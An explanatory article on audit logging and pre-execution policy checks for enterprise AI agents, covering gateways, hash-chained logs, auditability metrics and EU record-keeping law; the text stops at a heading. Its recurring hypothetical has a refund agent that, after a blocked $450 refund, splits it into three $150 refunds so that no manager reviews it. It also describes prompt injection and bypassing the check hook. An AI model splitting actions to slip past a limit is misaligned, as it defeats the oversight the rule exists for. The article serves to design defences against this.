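# Decision logging and pre-execution policy checks for enterprise AI agents

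## What are decision logs and pre-execution policy checks?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other software to reach a goal. A chatbot that only answers questions about a shop's returns policy becomes an agent when it is connected to the shop's payment system so that it can refund customers. Companies use agents to issue refunds, change database records, write and run code, and send messages to customers.

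A decision log is the stored record of an AI agent's proposed and executed actions, with their context, policy results and approvals. It helps answer questions raised afterwards, such as those from an auditor or a customer with a complaint. A pre-execution policy check tests an agent's proposed action before it takes effect, and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

### How far companies have deployed agents

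The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people online between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, an IDM article on the same survey, gives much lower figures for individual functions, with IT the highest at 12% and manufacturing at 3%.

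Other consultancies asked different questions and found broadly similar results. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 42% were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding their use, and 15% had scaled deployments in which several agents work together. Seventy per cent said that being unable to trust and govern agents was a barrier to going further. KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026 covered 2,131 senior executives in 20 countries, and 34% reported significant use of agents by their workforce, up from 25% in the first quarter, according to newmoney's *KPMG*, a Greek press report.

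These samples lean towards big companies, and the firms behind them sell advice on AI. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisation regularly used some kind of AI. The US Census Bureau's survey, which represents American businesses as a whole, gives much lower figures. The Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used any AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers count for more. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), also from the Bureau, shows that the share was still between 17% and 20% in the months up to early May. Agents are only one kind of AI use, so the share of American firms that have formally adopted them must be smaller still. For now, it is mostly large companies that deploy agents at scale, and even they tend to do so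 in only a few functions.

### The path of a tool call

A language model produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes as a structured request to run a named function with specific parameters. For example, a model might request a refund with `issue_refund(order="7731", amount=150, currency="USD")`. No money moves until another program executes the call, so a pre-execution check can run first.

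A single refund goes through roughly these steps:

1. The customer writes to the shop. The agent's framework, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, puts together the text that the model will read: the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available functions. The framework can record all of it.
2. The model produces a tool call. This is the proposal, and the decision log needs a copy now, before anyone knows whether the action will go ahead.
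3. The framework holds the call and sends it to a gateway, a service through which the agent's tool calls pass. There a policy engine, software that evaluates a proposed action against written rules, returns a decision. The gateway records the decision beside the proposal. If the decision is to escalate, the log also needs to show who approved or refused, and when.
4. If the decision is to allow, the gateway forwards the call to the payment system. That system may run checks of its own (it might refuse to return more than the customer paid) and then it moves the money.
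5. The result travels back to the framework, which adds it to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes a reply or another tool call, and the cycle starts again.

Not every company runs a separate gateway. Uchibeke works at APort Technologies, the firm behind a specification called the Open Agent Passport, which puts the check in a hook: a piece of code inside the framework that fires before each tool call and keeps the call waiting until a decision comes back. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and Claude Code, a coding agent, both offer such a hook. Uchibeke writes the operation as a function:

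authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

Here T is the tool call, P is a signed credential that lists what this agent may do, and Π is the policy. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate) and a signed log entry L. The tool call may run only if D is "allow". Because one operation does the check and produces the log entry, nobody has to remember to write the record.

Uchibeke states that this depends on the framework calling the hook correctly every time. An agent that can also run commands on a computer, or that holds its own copy of the payment system's key, may be able to issue a refund without going through the hook. That refund would not be checked or logged. Uchibeke also cites security guidance from the chip maker NVIDIA that application-level controls are insufficient, because the application can't see what happens inside a separate process once an agent has started it.

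Where the log is written matters for a similar reason. The payment system's ledger does not record refunds that the policy engine blocked. A log that only the hook writes can list a refund as allowed even though the payment system later rejected it.

### A refund in three parts

A hypothetical shop has a refund agent and one rule: the agent may refund less than $200 per call, and larger sums need a manager's approval. A customer asks for $450 back on a single order. The agent proposes the full refund, and the policy engine blocks it and returns the reason. Instead of going to a manager, the agent proposes three separate refunds of $150, and the policy engine allows all of them.

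| Call | Proposed refund | Decision | Recorded reason | Money sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | Blocked | Needs a manager | None |
| 2 | $150 | Allowed | Under $200 | $150 |
| 3 | $150 | Allowed | Under $200 | $150 |
| 4 | $150 | Allowed | Under $200 | $150 |

The customer has the full $450 and no manager has seen the case. Nobody hacked anything, and every component worked as its makers intended.

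Policies that check each action separately can easily miss problems that arise across several actions. Uchibeke's sample refund policy checks the amount against a per-transaction maximum, the currency against a list of supported currencies, and the stated reason against a list of accepted reasons. None of these rules adds up earlier refunds. The sample credential in the same paper sets a daily cap of $25,000, but three refunds of $150 would total far less than that. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* explains more generally that a model can read a request correctly, pick a permitted tool and make a valid call, yet the sequence as a whole can still produce the wrong result.

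Three questions about this case are worth keeping apart, because people tend to ask them in one breath and different controls answer them.

A decision log shows what happened. Someone who looks only at the payment ledger will find three refunds of $150, which could be for three faulty items. The blocked call for $450 shows that they were one refund split into three, but it appears only in a record that includes proposals as well as payments. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email and the agent tries again with changed content and gets a person's approval. If the record leaves out the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the second was an ordinary email or a way around the policy.

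A policy check determines only whether an action was allowed under the rule as written, and here the rule covers one call at a time. Each $150 refund therefore complied. But the shop presumably wanted a manager to look at large refunds, and by that standard the outcome was a failure. With a rule on the total per order, the engine would have stopped at the second refund, which brings the total to $300. An auditor could run the new rule over the old log, provided that each entry includes the order number. When the record lacks a field that a rule needs, Nian and colleagues call compliance undecidable, which is different from finding that the agent complied or broke the rule.

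Neither control establishes why the agent split the refund. The customer may have suggested it, or the shop's instructions may have put heavy weight on resolving complaints quickly. The block may also have contributed, because a model that is told a refund exceeds the $200 limit per call can infer which amounts will pass. Such messages have a purpose. In Uchibeke's specification, the check returns a reason code (a fixed label for the rule behind the decision) and a readable explanation so that the agent can tell the user why it refused. A good log narrows the possibilities because it holds the customer's messages and the exact wording of the block. It may also hold the model's stated reasons, which are some evidence, but they are output from the same model and don't prove that those reasons produced the action.

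Nian and colleagues also ask what happened when an agent acted, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They don't ask why the agent acted, which seems reasonable. The shop can establish who wrote a per-call limit with no limit on the total, and who deployed the agent, without explaining what happened inside the model. But a customer whose refund the agent refused will want to know why.

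### How the check differs from other controls

The shop could write in the agent's instructions that refunds of $200 or more need a manager. The model reads this along with everything else in the conversation and will probably comply most of the time, but nothing enforces it. A customer could talk the model out of following the instruction, and an attacker could override it by planting commands in a document that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Uchibeke makes the same point about safety training, which shifts a model's behaviour in general without guaranteeing any particular output. A policy engine that compares 450 with 200 gets the same result whatever the conversation contains. However, an instruction such as "Do not split a refund to get under the limit" takes only a minute to write and covers the invented case exactly, if the model follows it.

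Access rights give coarser control. An administrator decides in advance which systems the agent can reach, ideally following the principle of least privilege, which gives the agent only the access its task needs. A refund agent with no access to payroll cannot change anyone's salary, so nobody has to write a rule about salaries. But the agent does need the right to issue refunds, and that right alone would allow a $450 refund as well as a $150 one. Uchibeke makes a similar distinction for identity standards such as OAuth, a widely used way of letting one program act in another on a user's behalf: they establish who the agent is, but not whether a particular call, with a particular amount, should go ahead.

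A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses an agent can touch. It suits agents that write and run code, and it can contain a process that a check on tool calls would miss. It would do little to prevent the shop's $450 refund, because the request is properly formed and goes to a system the agent is allowed to contact; only the amount is wrong. Uchibeke notes that sandboxes enforce no spending limits and do not stop legitimate-looking requests with harmful parameters.

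Monitoring after the event includes the dashboards, traces and alerts that most companies use to watch their software. TechTarget objects that such monitoring explains outcomes when it may be too late to prevent them, and its article recommends moving from "decide and act" to "decide, validate and then act". How much the delay matters depends on the action. A shop can write off $450 or ask for it back, but it cannot recall an email that disclosed one customer's details to another. Unlike the shop's check, monitoring can look across many calls. An alert for several refunds on one order would have detected the split shortly after the money left.

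A policy check has a fairly narrow role. It compares one proposed action with written rules just before the action takes effect. Uchibeke's list of what the specification does not defend against includes actions within an agent's authorised scope that have unintended side effects. Three refunds of $150 come very close to that description.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which business writing tends to treat as the same thing. Accountability is the goal, and it is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the agent did, comparing it with policy and deciding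 who was responsible. In the shop, the manager who goes through the four calls is auditing. The shop's system is auditable if the manager can read the four calls in enough detail and has grounds to believe that nobody has altered them.

Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they define accountability by what an auditor can establish from the evidence. It is less obvious in the everyday sense of accountability. A shop that refunds the wrong customer has to correct the mistake whether or not it kept a log. But without a log, it can't identify which part of its system went wrong or demonstrate this to an outsider.

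Nian and colleagues accept that blocking harmful actions matters a great deal, but argue that records are still needed to explain blocked actions, trace allowed ones, and show where a person's decision to override the check came from. In the invented case, the check blocked the $450 refund, but without a record of that block, the three payments that followed would look innocent. Checks don't always produce such records. Nian and colleagues examined two research systems that test agents' actions at runtime, AgentSpec and AGrail, and found that neither stores a durable audit record.

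They also assert that most deployed agent systems cannot answer their three questions with confidence. That may well be right, but their evidence is indirect. They used a scanner they had built to search six open-source agent projects for security flaws, and reasoned that code with 617 such findings is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. They acknowledge that they did not examine any company's live deployment. Some companies may keep better internal records than public code suggests.

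## What must a log record for an agent's actions to be reconstructed?

What a log needs to hold depends on what an auditor has to be able to conclude from it. Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a verdict in five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is the finding (comply or violate) under a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the record's protection against later changes. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, which is how Nian and colleagues arrive at five dimensions of auditability.

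### The five dimensions

Action recoverability supplies s and has two metrics. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of fields needed for reconstruction that the record keeps, averaged over the recorded actions. The shop's payment ledger holds three of the four proposed refunds, so its coverage rate is 0.75. If an auditor needs the order number, amount, currency, decision and reason, and the ledger keeps only the first three, its fidelity is 0.6. A log that recorded only that `issue_refund` was called four times would have a coverage rate of 1 and a fidelity close to zero.

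Lifecycle coverage, which supplies c, divides a run into phases, such as a first attempt, a retry or an approval. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of phases that an auditor can identify from the record, and gap burden is the total length, in steps or time, of the phases that the auditor can't identify. In the ledger, the first attempt is missing and nothing marks the three payments as retries, so phase coverage is zero and the gap burden is four steps.

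Policy checkability is whether an auditor can tell from the record if the agent followed the rules. The structural policy decidability rate is the share of rules for which the record is enough to decide this, and audit detection latency is the time between a violation and when it can be detected from the record. Nian and colleagues restrict policy checkability to rules that a program can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer would not qualify.

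To attribute responsibility, an auditor must be able to use the log to trace an action from whatever carried it out back to whoever started it, perhaps through several agents and outside services. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain is recorded, and attribution chain depth is the average length of the chain an auditor can recover. If a customer-service agent passes a refund to a separate payments agent, a log that names only the payments agent omits the start of the chain.

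Evidence integrity has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures. The companion metric, verification cost, is the time needed to check the whole record.

A run counts as auditable if it meets thresholds on seven of these ten metrics. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe how convenient an audit is and don't affect the result.

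### Are all five necessary?

Nian and colleagues claim that all five dimensions are necessary, and argue that each can fail while the others hold. A log can contain every call but lack the approval field, or it can be complete but sit in a database that any administrator can edit. The claim holds for their own verdict, because they derived the dimensions from its five parts. But some questions don't require all five. A manager who only wants to know whether any single refund exceeded $200 can check the amounts in the ledger without a responsibility chain.

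Lifecycle coverage is the hardest to keep separate. The paper's list of policy-relevant actions already includes tool invocations and approvals, so a log with perfect action recoverability would include the blocked $450 call, with timestamps placing it before the payments. The log might still lack a link identifying the later calls as retries of the blocked one. That link matters, but it could equally well be one more required field.

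How much integrity an audit needs depends on who has to trust the log. The manager who runs the gateway may reasonably trust an unprotected log, but a customer's lawyer probably won't. The formal definition lets each company set its own thresholds, though a company that accepts level 0 on a dimension has in effect dropped it from the audit. Nian and colleagues don't say where to set the thresholds. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that five dimensions are enough and have not yet measured all five on a single system. For now the framework is more useful for finding gaps in a log than for certifying that the log is adequate.

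### A record of the blocked refund

The table gives a sample record, with invented values, for the blocked $450 call and the first $150 retry. Most of its fields follow *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard format from the security company CyberSecAI.

| Field | Blocked $450 call | First $150 retry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | 1 | 2 | Order of events |
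| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:02:19 | Comparison with the payment system's clock |
| Session | 518 | 518 | Groups calls from one conversation |
| Agent and version | refund-agent 2.1 | refund-agent 2.1 | Attribution, effects of an update |
| Acting for | Customer 88 | Customer 88 | Start of the responsibility chain |
| Recorded by | Gateway | Gateway | Whether the agent wrote its own record |
| Function | `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` | What the agent proposed |
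| Arguments | Order 7731, $450 | Order 7731, $150 | Input to rules on amounts and totals |
| Policy version | Refund rules 3 | Refund rules 3 | Which rule applied that day |
| Decision | Denied | Allowed | Result of the check |
| Reason code | SHOP_LIMIT_EXCEEDED | None | Rule behind a denial |
| Approver | None | None | Whether a manager agreed |
| Retry of | None | Record 1 | Link between the attempts |
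| Phase | Before execution | Before execution | Whether the check came first |
| Previous fingerprint | 3a90 | 7c1e | Detection of later changes |

The other two retries look like the first, with new times and fingerprints. Sharif's draft also calls for a record after each action that moves money, at least in systems that EU law classes as high-risk, so the case would produce seven records, one for the denial and two for each of the three refunds that went through. A denial always needs a record written before execution, because a log entry made afterwards is no evidence that anything stopped the action.

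Some fields in the table differ from the draft. The draft defines nine standard reason codes, such as one for revoked agent credentials, but none covers an amount over a limit, so the shop has to define its own. The draft also has no field for linking a retry to an earlier refusal. The gateway could fill in such a field by matching order numbers within a session.

The biggest departure is in the row for arguments. For privacy, Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the record and stores only a fingerprint of them, so an auditor reading the log alone would not see $450 or $150. The amount does appear in the draft's worked example, a £500 transfer, but in an optional field meant for the estimated cost of running the action.

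### Proposition 1

If the shop now adopts the rule on totals, refunds totaling $200 or more on one order will need a manager's approval. An auditor who applies the rule to the old log would find a total above the limit and "None" in the approver field, which is a violation under the new rule.

If the gateway had never recorded approvers, the log would show the same orders and amounts whether or not a manager had agreed to every refund by phone. The auditor could not tell from the log whether the rule had been broken.

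Nian and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. Let F_π be the set of fields that a policy π requires, and let S_π be the steps whose records could help to decide it, including any approval steps. If some field f in F_π is missing from the recorded information about every step in S_π, then

π(L) = ⊥

where L is the log and ⊥ means undecidable. The proof is short. To decide the policy, an auditor needs every required field to appear somewhere in the relevant records, and f appears in none of them. A million more refund records without an approver field would not help.

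The paper calls the result "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from what "required" means. The rule on totals requires the approver field only once an order's refunds reach $200, because an order with a single $150 refund complies whether or not anyone approved it. Even when a log contains a required field, it may not have enough information to determine compliance. For example, it may name the manager who approved one large refund but not who approved the next. "Undecidable" here means undecidable from the log alone, so other evidence, such as an email from the manager, might settle the matter.

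Real logs often lack details needed to reconstruct an agent's actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent records through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so for any rule that depended on earlier events, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

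### What the model had read

A record of tool calls doesn't show what was in the model's context when it proposed them. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, argue that many failures happen when the framework moves information between calls. In a long conversation, for example, the framework replaces older messages with a summary. In one test suite they cite, the summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. If the shop had told its agent never to split a refund, a summary could have dropped that instruction before the agent proposed the first $150. The tool calls would look the same whether or not the instruction was still in the context.

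They propose writing a record at each such transfer, with the source of every piece of text, a fingerprint of the input and output, and a list of constraints kept or dropped. Even the full text of a request may not be enough, because model servers cache intermediate results. Shah and Kathrotia report that cached material from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. For a refund agent, a copy of the model's input and the version of the instructions would probably cover most disputes. The more detailed records make more sense for agents that work for hours and carry memories from one task to the next.

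### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data produces a completely different fingerprint. Sharif's draft uses SHA-256, a public function whose output is 64 characters long. The fingerprints below are made-up examples, shortened to four characters.

1. The gateway opens the session with a starting record, whose field for the previous fingerprint is empty.
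2. It puts that record's fields into a fixed order, so that the same data always gives the same bytes, and computes the fingerprint: 3a90.
3. It writes 3a90 into record 1, the blocked $450 call. The fingerprint of record 1, which now includes 3a90, is 7c1e.
4. It writes 7c1e into record 2, and continues in the same way until the session ends.

In the draft's notation, where JCS is the method that fixes the order of the fields:

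prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

To check the log, an auditor recomputes each record's fingerprint and compares it with the copy in the next record. Suppose an employee has changed $450 to $150 in record 1 to make the denial look like a glitch. Record 1's fingerprint is now b20f, but record 2 still holds 7c1e, so the auditor knows that somebody has altered either record 1 or the copy of its fingerprint in record 2. The employee could write b20f into record 2, but that would change record 2's fingerprint, which would then no longer match the copy in record 3.

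The chain is much weaker against someone who can rewrite the whole file. SHA-256 uses no secret, so that person can recompute every later fingerprint. On Sharif's timings of about 0.1 milliseconds a record, this would take less than a millisecond for the shop's seven records. The chain also doesn't show if someone has deleted the last two records, because those that remain still match each other. Sharif's draft therefore recommends a closing record that contains the number of records and a fingerprint covering the whole session, and advises companies to keep a copy of that fingerprint in a separate system.

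### Signatures and outside timestamps

The gateway uses a private key to add a digital signature to each record, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To rewrite a signed log, a forger needs the private key as well as access to the file.

Nian and colleagues' integrity scale ranks signed logs highest, but it leaves out who holds the signing key. A company that runs the gateway, stores the log and keeps the key can rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. For this reason, Emirdag (2026) objects to logs that the operator controls and asks for evidence to be held independently. Hood (2026) has the platform that runs the log sign its entries so that the agent can't forge them, but the company still can if it runs the platform itself. Sharif suggests keeping one copy for everyday searches and another that nobody can edit, with a compliance team or an outside auditor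 in charge of the uneditable copy.

To guard against backdating, the gateway sends a record's fingerprint to an outside time-stamping authority, which returns it with a time and the authority's signature. This proves that the record existed by that time. Sharif estimates that the request takes between 50 and 200 milliseconds, compared with about two for signing, so he recommends sending records in batches. But if a policy check's record is timestamped ten minutes after a payment, the timestamp cannot show that the check came before the payment.

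Without such a timestamp, only the recording software's own label indicates that a record was written before execution. In Sharif's worked example, a sanctions check record is labeled as written before the call, yet it contains the call's full duration of 145 milliseconds, which could not be known until the call ended. Verifying the chain would not reveal this contradiction.

None of these methods can prove that a log is complete. A refund that bypasses the gateway leaves no record to chain, and the rest of the log still passes every test. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels as an open problem, along with attacks that flood a log with events. The shop can catch some gaps by checking the payment ledger for payments that have no log entry, but this won't reveal missing records of denials.

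A chained log cannot prove that an entry was true when it was written. If the gateway records "approved by manager" because a message in the conversation claimed so, the chain preserves the false entry. In a replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line of text defeated a simple check of where information came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to match each tool result to a call that the framework had issued, and to ignore any claims about origin in the text itself. Signing a log later doesn't repair it because, as Nian and colleagues note, a late signature covers only the period after signing.

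### Current formats and their status

No finished standard yet exists for agent logs. The closest thing to a common vocabulary is from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies already use to monitor software. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the steps of an agent's work, where a span is a timed record of one operation. An April 2026 copy marks the conventions as "Development". The project has since moved them to their own repository, according to a notice on its *Generative AI semantic conventions* page. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June and reports no official release as of 21 August. Some of the names are therefore likely to change after companies adopt them.

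Shared names help engineers compare systems, but they don't make records hard to alter. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that a company can send its chained records through the same monitoring tools as its spans, so it wouldn't have to build a second pipeline.

The other proposals are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif's cover page gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but the IETF's listing for the first version describes it as an individual submission with no publication stream and no intended status, so that status is only the author's intention. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Emirdag's draft expires on 15 October 2026 and Hood's on 27 November. Another draft,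 from the IETF (2026) archive, examines whether an agent's recorded output faithfully represents what happened, and had an expiry date of 29 August. A May 2026 draft on the IETF site proposes an architecture that links intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across several systems. These links are the part of the responsibility chain most often missing from logs.

A vendor that advertises an "IETF audit format" is therefore describing a proposal. The drafts are still useful as lists of fields.

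### When the logs are missing

Nian and colleagues suggest that developers publish an "Auditability Card", six questions about what their system records. The last question is what happens when logs are missing or detached from the output. Their sample answer for Aegis, a pre-execution firewall from the same research group, is that it has no built-in recovery.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the group's own attempt at recovery. It deals with text that several agents wrote together and someone then copied into a report or an email without the logs. The method has to be in place before the agents write the text. Each agent has a secret key, and as its model picks each token (a word or part of one), the key slightly raises the chance of some choices and lowers that of others, in a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds all the keys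 later scores each stretch of text against every agent, looks for points where the best match changes, and assigns each passage between those points to the agent that matches it best.

With four to six agents, this method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models given only the text stayed below 33%. Two existing watermarking methods adapted to the task reached between 74% and 84%, so most of the gain over the language models seems to come from having any hidden signal at all.

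In a separate experiment, a language model searched transcripts of failed tasks for the agent that had caused each failure, using one of three search methods. The researchers then removed the agents' names and repeated the search with and without the hidden signal. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the search identified the right agent.

| Search method | Names present, with signal | Names removed, with signal | Names removed, no signal |
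|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.16 | 24.45 | 4.17 |
| Step by step | 33.13 | 21.51 | 0.00 |
| Repeated halving | 42.71 | 21.98 | 0.00 |

So the signal raises accuracy from almost nothing, but a company that relied on it after losing the agents' names would still blame the wrong agent in more than three cases out of four. The first column shows that finding the responsible agent is hard even with good records. These percentages measure how often the agent that caused the problem was identified, while the 82% to 87% above measure how often a sentence's author was identified, which is an easier task.

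The method assumes that every agent cooperates and does not cover deliberate forgery. Heavy rewriting also degrades the signal. The method would help the shop little because a refund request contains hardly any free text, and analyzing the agent's final email cannot recover the amount of a blocked call or the name of an approver. A field can be recovered only if a record held it or it left some other trace.

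### Full records and privacy

The most useful record for an auditor also contains the most information about the customer, including names, messages and perhaps a medical reason for returning a product. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need. Nian and colleagues treat this conflict as a constraint on how to design the evidence, but acknowledge that they don't establish which privacy protections leave a record good enough for an audit.

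Redaction is the simplest remedy. The gateway replaces names and addresses with placeholders and keeps the amount, the order number and the decision. Redacted logs work for checking rules about numbers, but less well for settling a dispute over what the customer asked for.

Sharif goes further and stores only fingerprints of the content, on the grounds that nobody can reverse them. But a short, predictable input can be found by guessing. If the shop has 10,000 order numbers and gives refunds in whole dollars up to $1,000, there are ten million possible combinations, and an ordinary laptop can compute the fingerprint of each one in seconds and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed fingerprints, which need a secret to compute, and an encrypted store with restricted access for any full text that a reviewer may need. Under Proposition 1, the rule on totals is still undecidable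 unless the auditor can also open the encrypted store, because nobody can add up amounts that the log doesn't contain.

Keeping logs for less time reduces the harm from a leak, but it also means the company can resolve fewer old disputes. Sharif recommends keeping logs for twelve months for high-risk systems and six months for others. But when an agent has long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia want the company to keep the conversation that a stored memory came from for as long as the memory lasts, which could be years.

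A customer may also ask a company to erase their data under Article 17 of the GDPR, though there are exceptions, including for data that the law obliges the company to keep. Deleting a record would break the hash chain, so Sharif proposes leaving a tombstone, which removes the content but keeps the record's number, time and original fingerprint. The next record in the chain can then still be checked against that fingerprint. An auditor can see that the content was deleted but has to trust the stated reason. An employee could hide the $450 denial by falsely claiming that the customer had requested erasure, which is a good reason to keep erasure requests on file.

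### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness. An ordinary refund agent would most likely not count as high-risk. Under Article 12, developers must build high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period.

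The Act describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but mostly doesn't specify which fields they must contain. It doesn't mention hash chains. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including who verified a match. Sharif's compliance checklist presents that list as if it applied to every high-risk system.

Many guides also give the wrong date for the high-risk duties. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Sharif's draft still has the old date, although it was revised three weeks after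 the amendment took effect.

Two technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, prEN 18229-1 covers what the instructions for use must explain and how a company uses risk management to choose which events to log. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) writes that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one maps it to the Act, so that a company that follows the European standard can presume that it complies.

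Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and was still listed at that stage in September. In January, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European edition of the logging standard. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months with the finished text before the first deadline.

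Older record-keeping rules already apply to financial firms that use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokerages to keep their business communications for at least three years. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. A brokerage whose agent emails clients about their investments should therefore expect to keep those emails as it would an employee's. Rule 17a-4 also has stricter requirements than the AI Act for protecting records from alteration. A firm must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which it can recreate the original.

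## How does a rule-based check stop an action, and how well does it work in tests?

A rule-based check decides whether to allow an agent's call before it runs, using the written rules and the facts available at that moment. A log can also show that an agent split a $450 refund into three, but only after the money has been paid out. The same inputs and rules always produce the same decision, so an engineer can test the check in advance.

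### The check, step by step

Uchibeke sets out the procedure as a short algorithm, and so do Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*. Combined and applied to the shop's $450 refund, the two give these steps:

1. **Intercept the call.** The gateway receives `issue_refund(order="7731", amount=450)` and keeps it from the payment system.
2. **Identify the agent and the user.** The policy engine verifies the agent's signed credential and confirms that nobody has suspended it. The gateway also attaches the identity of the customer for whom the agent is acting.
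3. **Find the policy.** The engine looks for refunds in the list of things this agent may do, and then fetches the refund policy. If either is missing, it denies the call.
4. **Evaluate the arguments.** The engine takes the rules one at a time and stops at the first that the call breaks. Here 450 is over the limit.
5. **Return a decision.** The engine denies the call and gives a reason code. If the call had broken no rule, the engine would have returned "allow" or "escalate".
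6. **Log the decision.** This happens before anything runs.
7. **Execute the call, if the decision was to allow it.** Sigdel and Baral's version can also alter a call before it runs, for instance to clean up an argument, and can strip passwords from the result.
8. **Log the outcome.** The gateway records what the payment system did and updates any running counts, such as the number of calls that the agent has made.

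The $450 call gets as far as step 6.

Uchibeke allows only simple rules that compare numbers or look for a value in a list. A policy typically has three to eight of them, so the check runs quickly and always finishes. A company that wants to allow a payment only if a manager has agreed and the amount is below a 30-day average needs a rule language that can express more complex conditions.

The order of the steps matters too. In Uchibeke's algorithm the engine considers escalation last, after the call has passed every other rule. The $450 refund breaks the limit, so the engine denies it and never reaches the line that would send it to a manager. The shop could turn on the setting that requires approval, but the algorithm applies that setting to every call under the agent's credential, including a $5 refund. Uchibeke also acknowledges that the reference software doesn't yet implement escalation.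 Sigdel and Baral come closer to what the shop wants, because they add up a risk score for each call:

R(call) = w_t · r(tool) + w_a · r(args) + w_c · r(context)

Each r is a risk rating for the function, its arguments or the circumstances, and each w is a weight the company chooses. A call needs approval when R reaches a threshold, so a large refund can require a manager's approval while small ones are processed without it.

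### Default denial and failing closed

Default denial means that the engine blocks any call that no rule permits. It is independent of failing closed, which means that the gateway blocks a call when it can't complete the check, perhaps because the policy engine is down or a required field is missing.

Uchibeke's design denies a call by default when the agent tries a function outside its list or when nobody has written a policy for that function. But the rules within a policy only list reasons to deny, so a call that matches none of them passes. The sample refund policy has no rule about which account receives the money, so if the refund function lets the agent choose the account, a $150 refund to a stranger would go through.

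Uchibeke reports how failing closed worked in a public contest in which people tried to trick a banking agent. Of the engine's 2,419 denials, 173 were for calls with missing fields or values of the wrong type, so these broken requests gained the attackers nothing. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) applies the same principle to calls that are too complicated to inspect. Its gateway reads text nested up to 32 levels deep in a call's arguments and treats the call as suspicious if anything is nested deeper.

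If the check fails closed, an outage of the policy engine also stops every refund. A shop can tolerate that for an hour. For an agent that moves traffic away from failing servers, a blocked action could do more harm than an unchecked one, so its operator might reasonably let some calls through. Uchibeke's specification permits this for development and migration, and the log records that the operator has done it.

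### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

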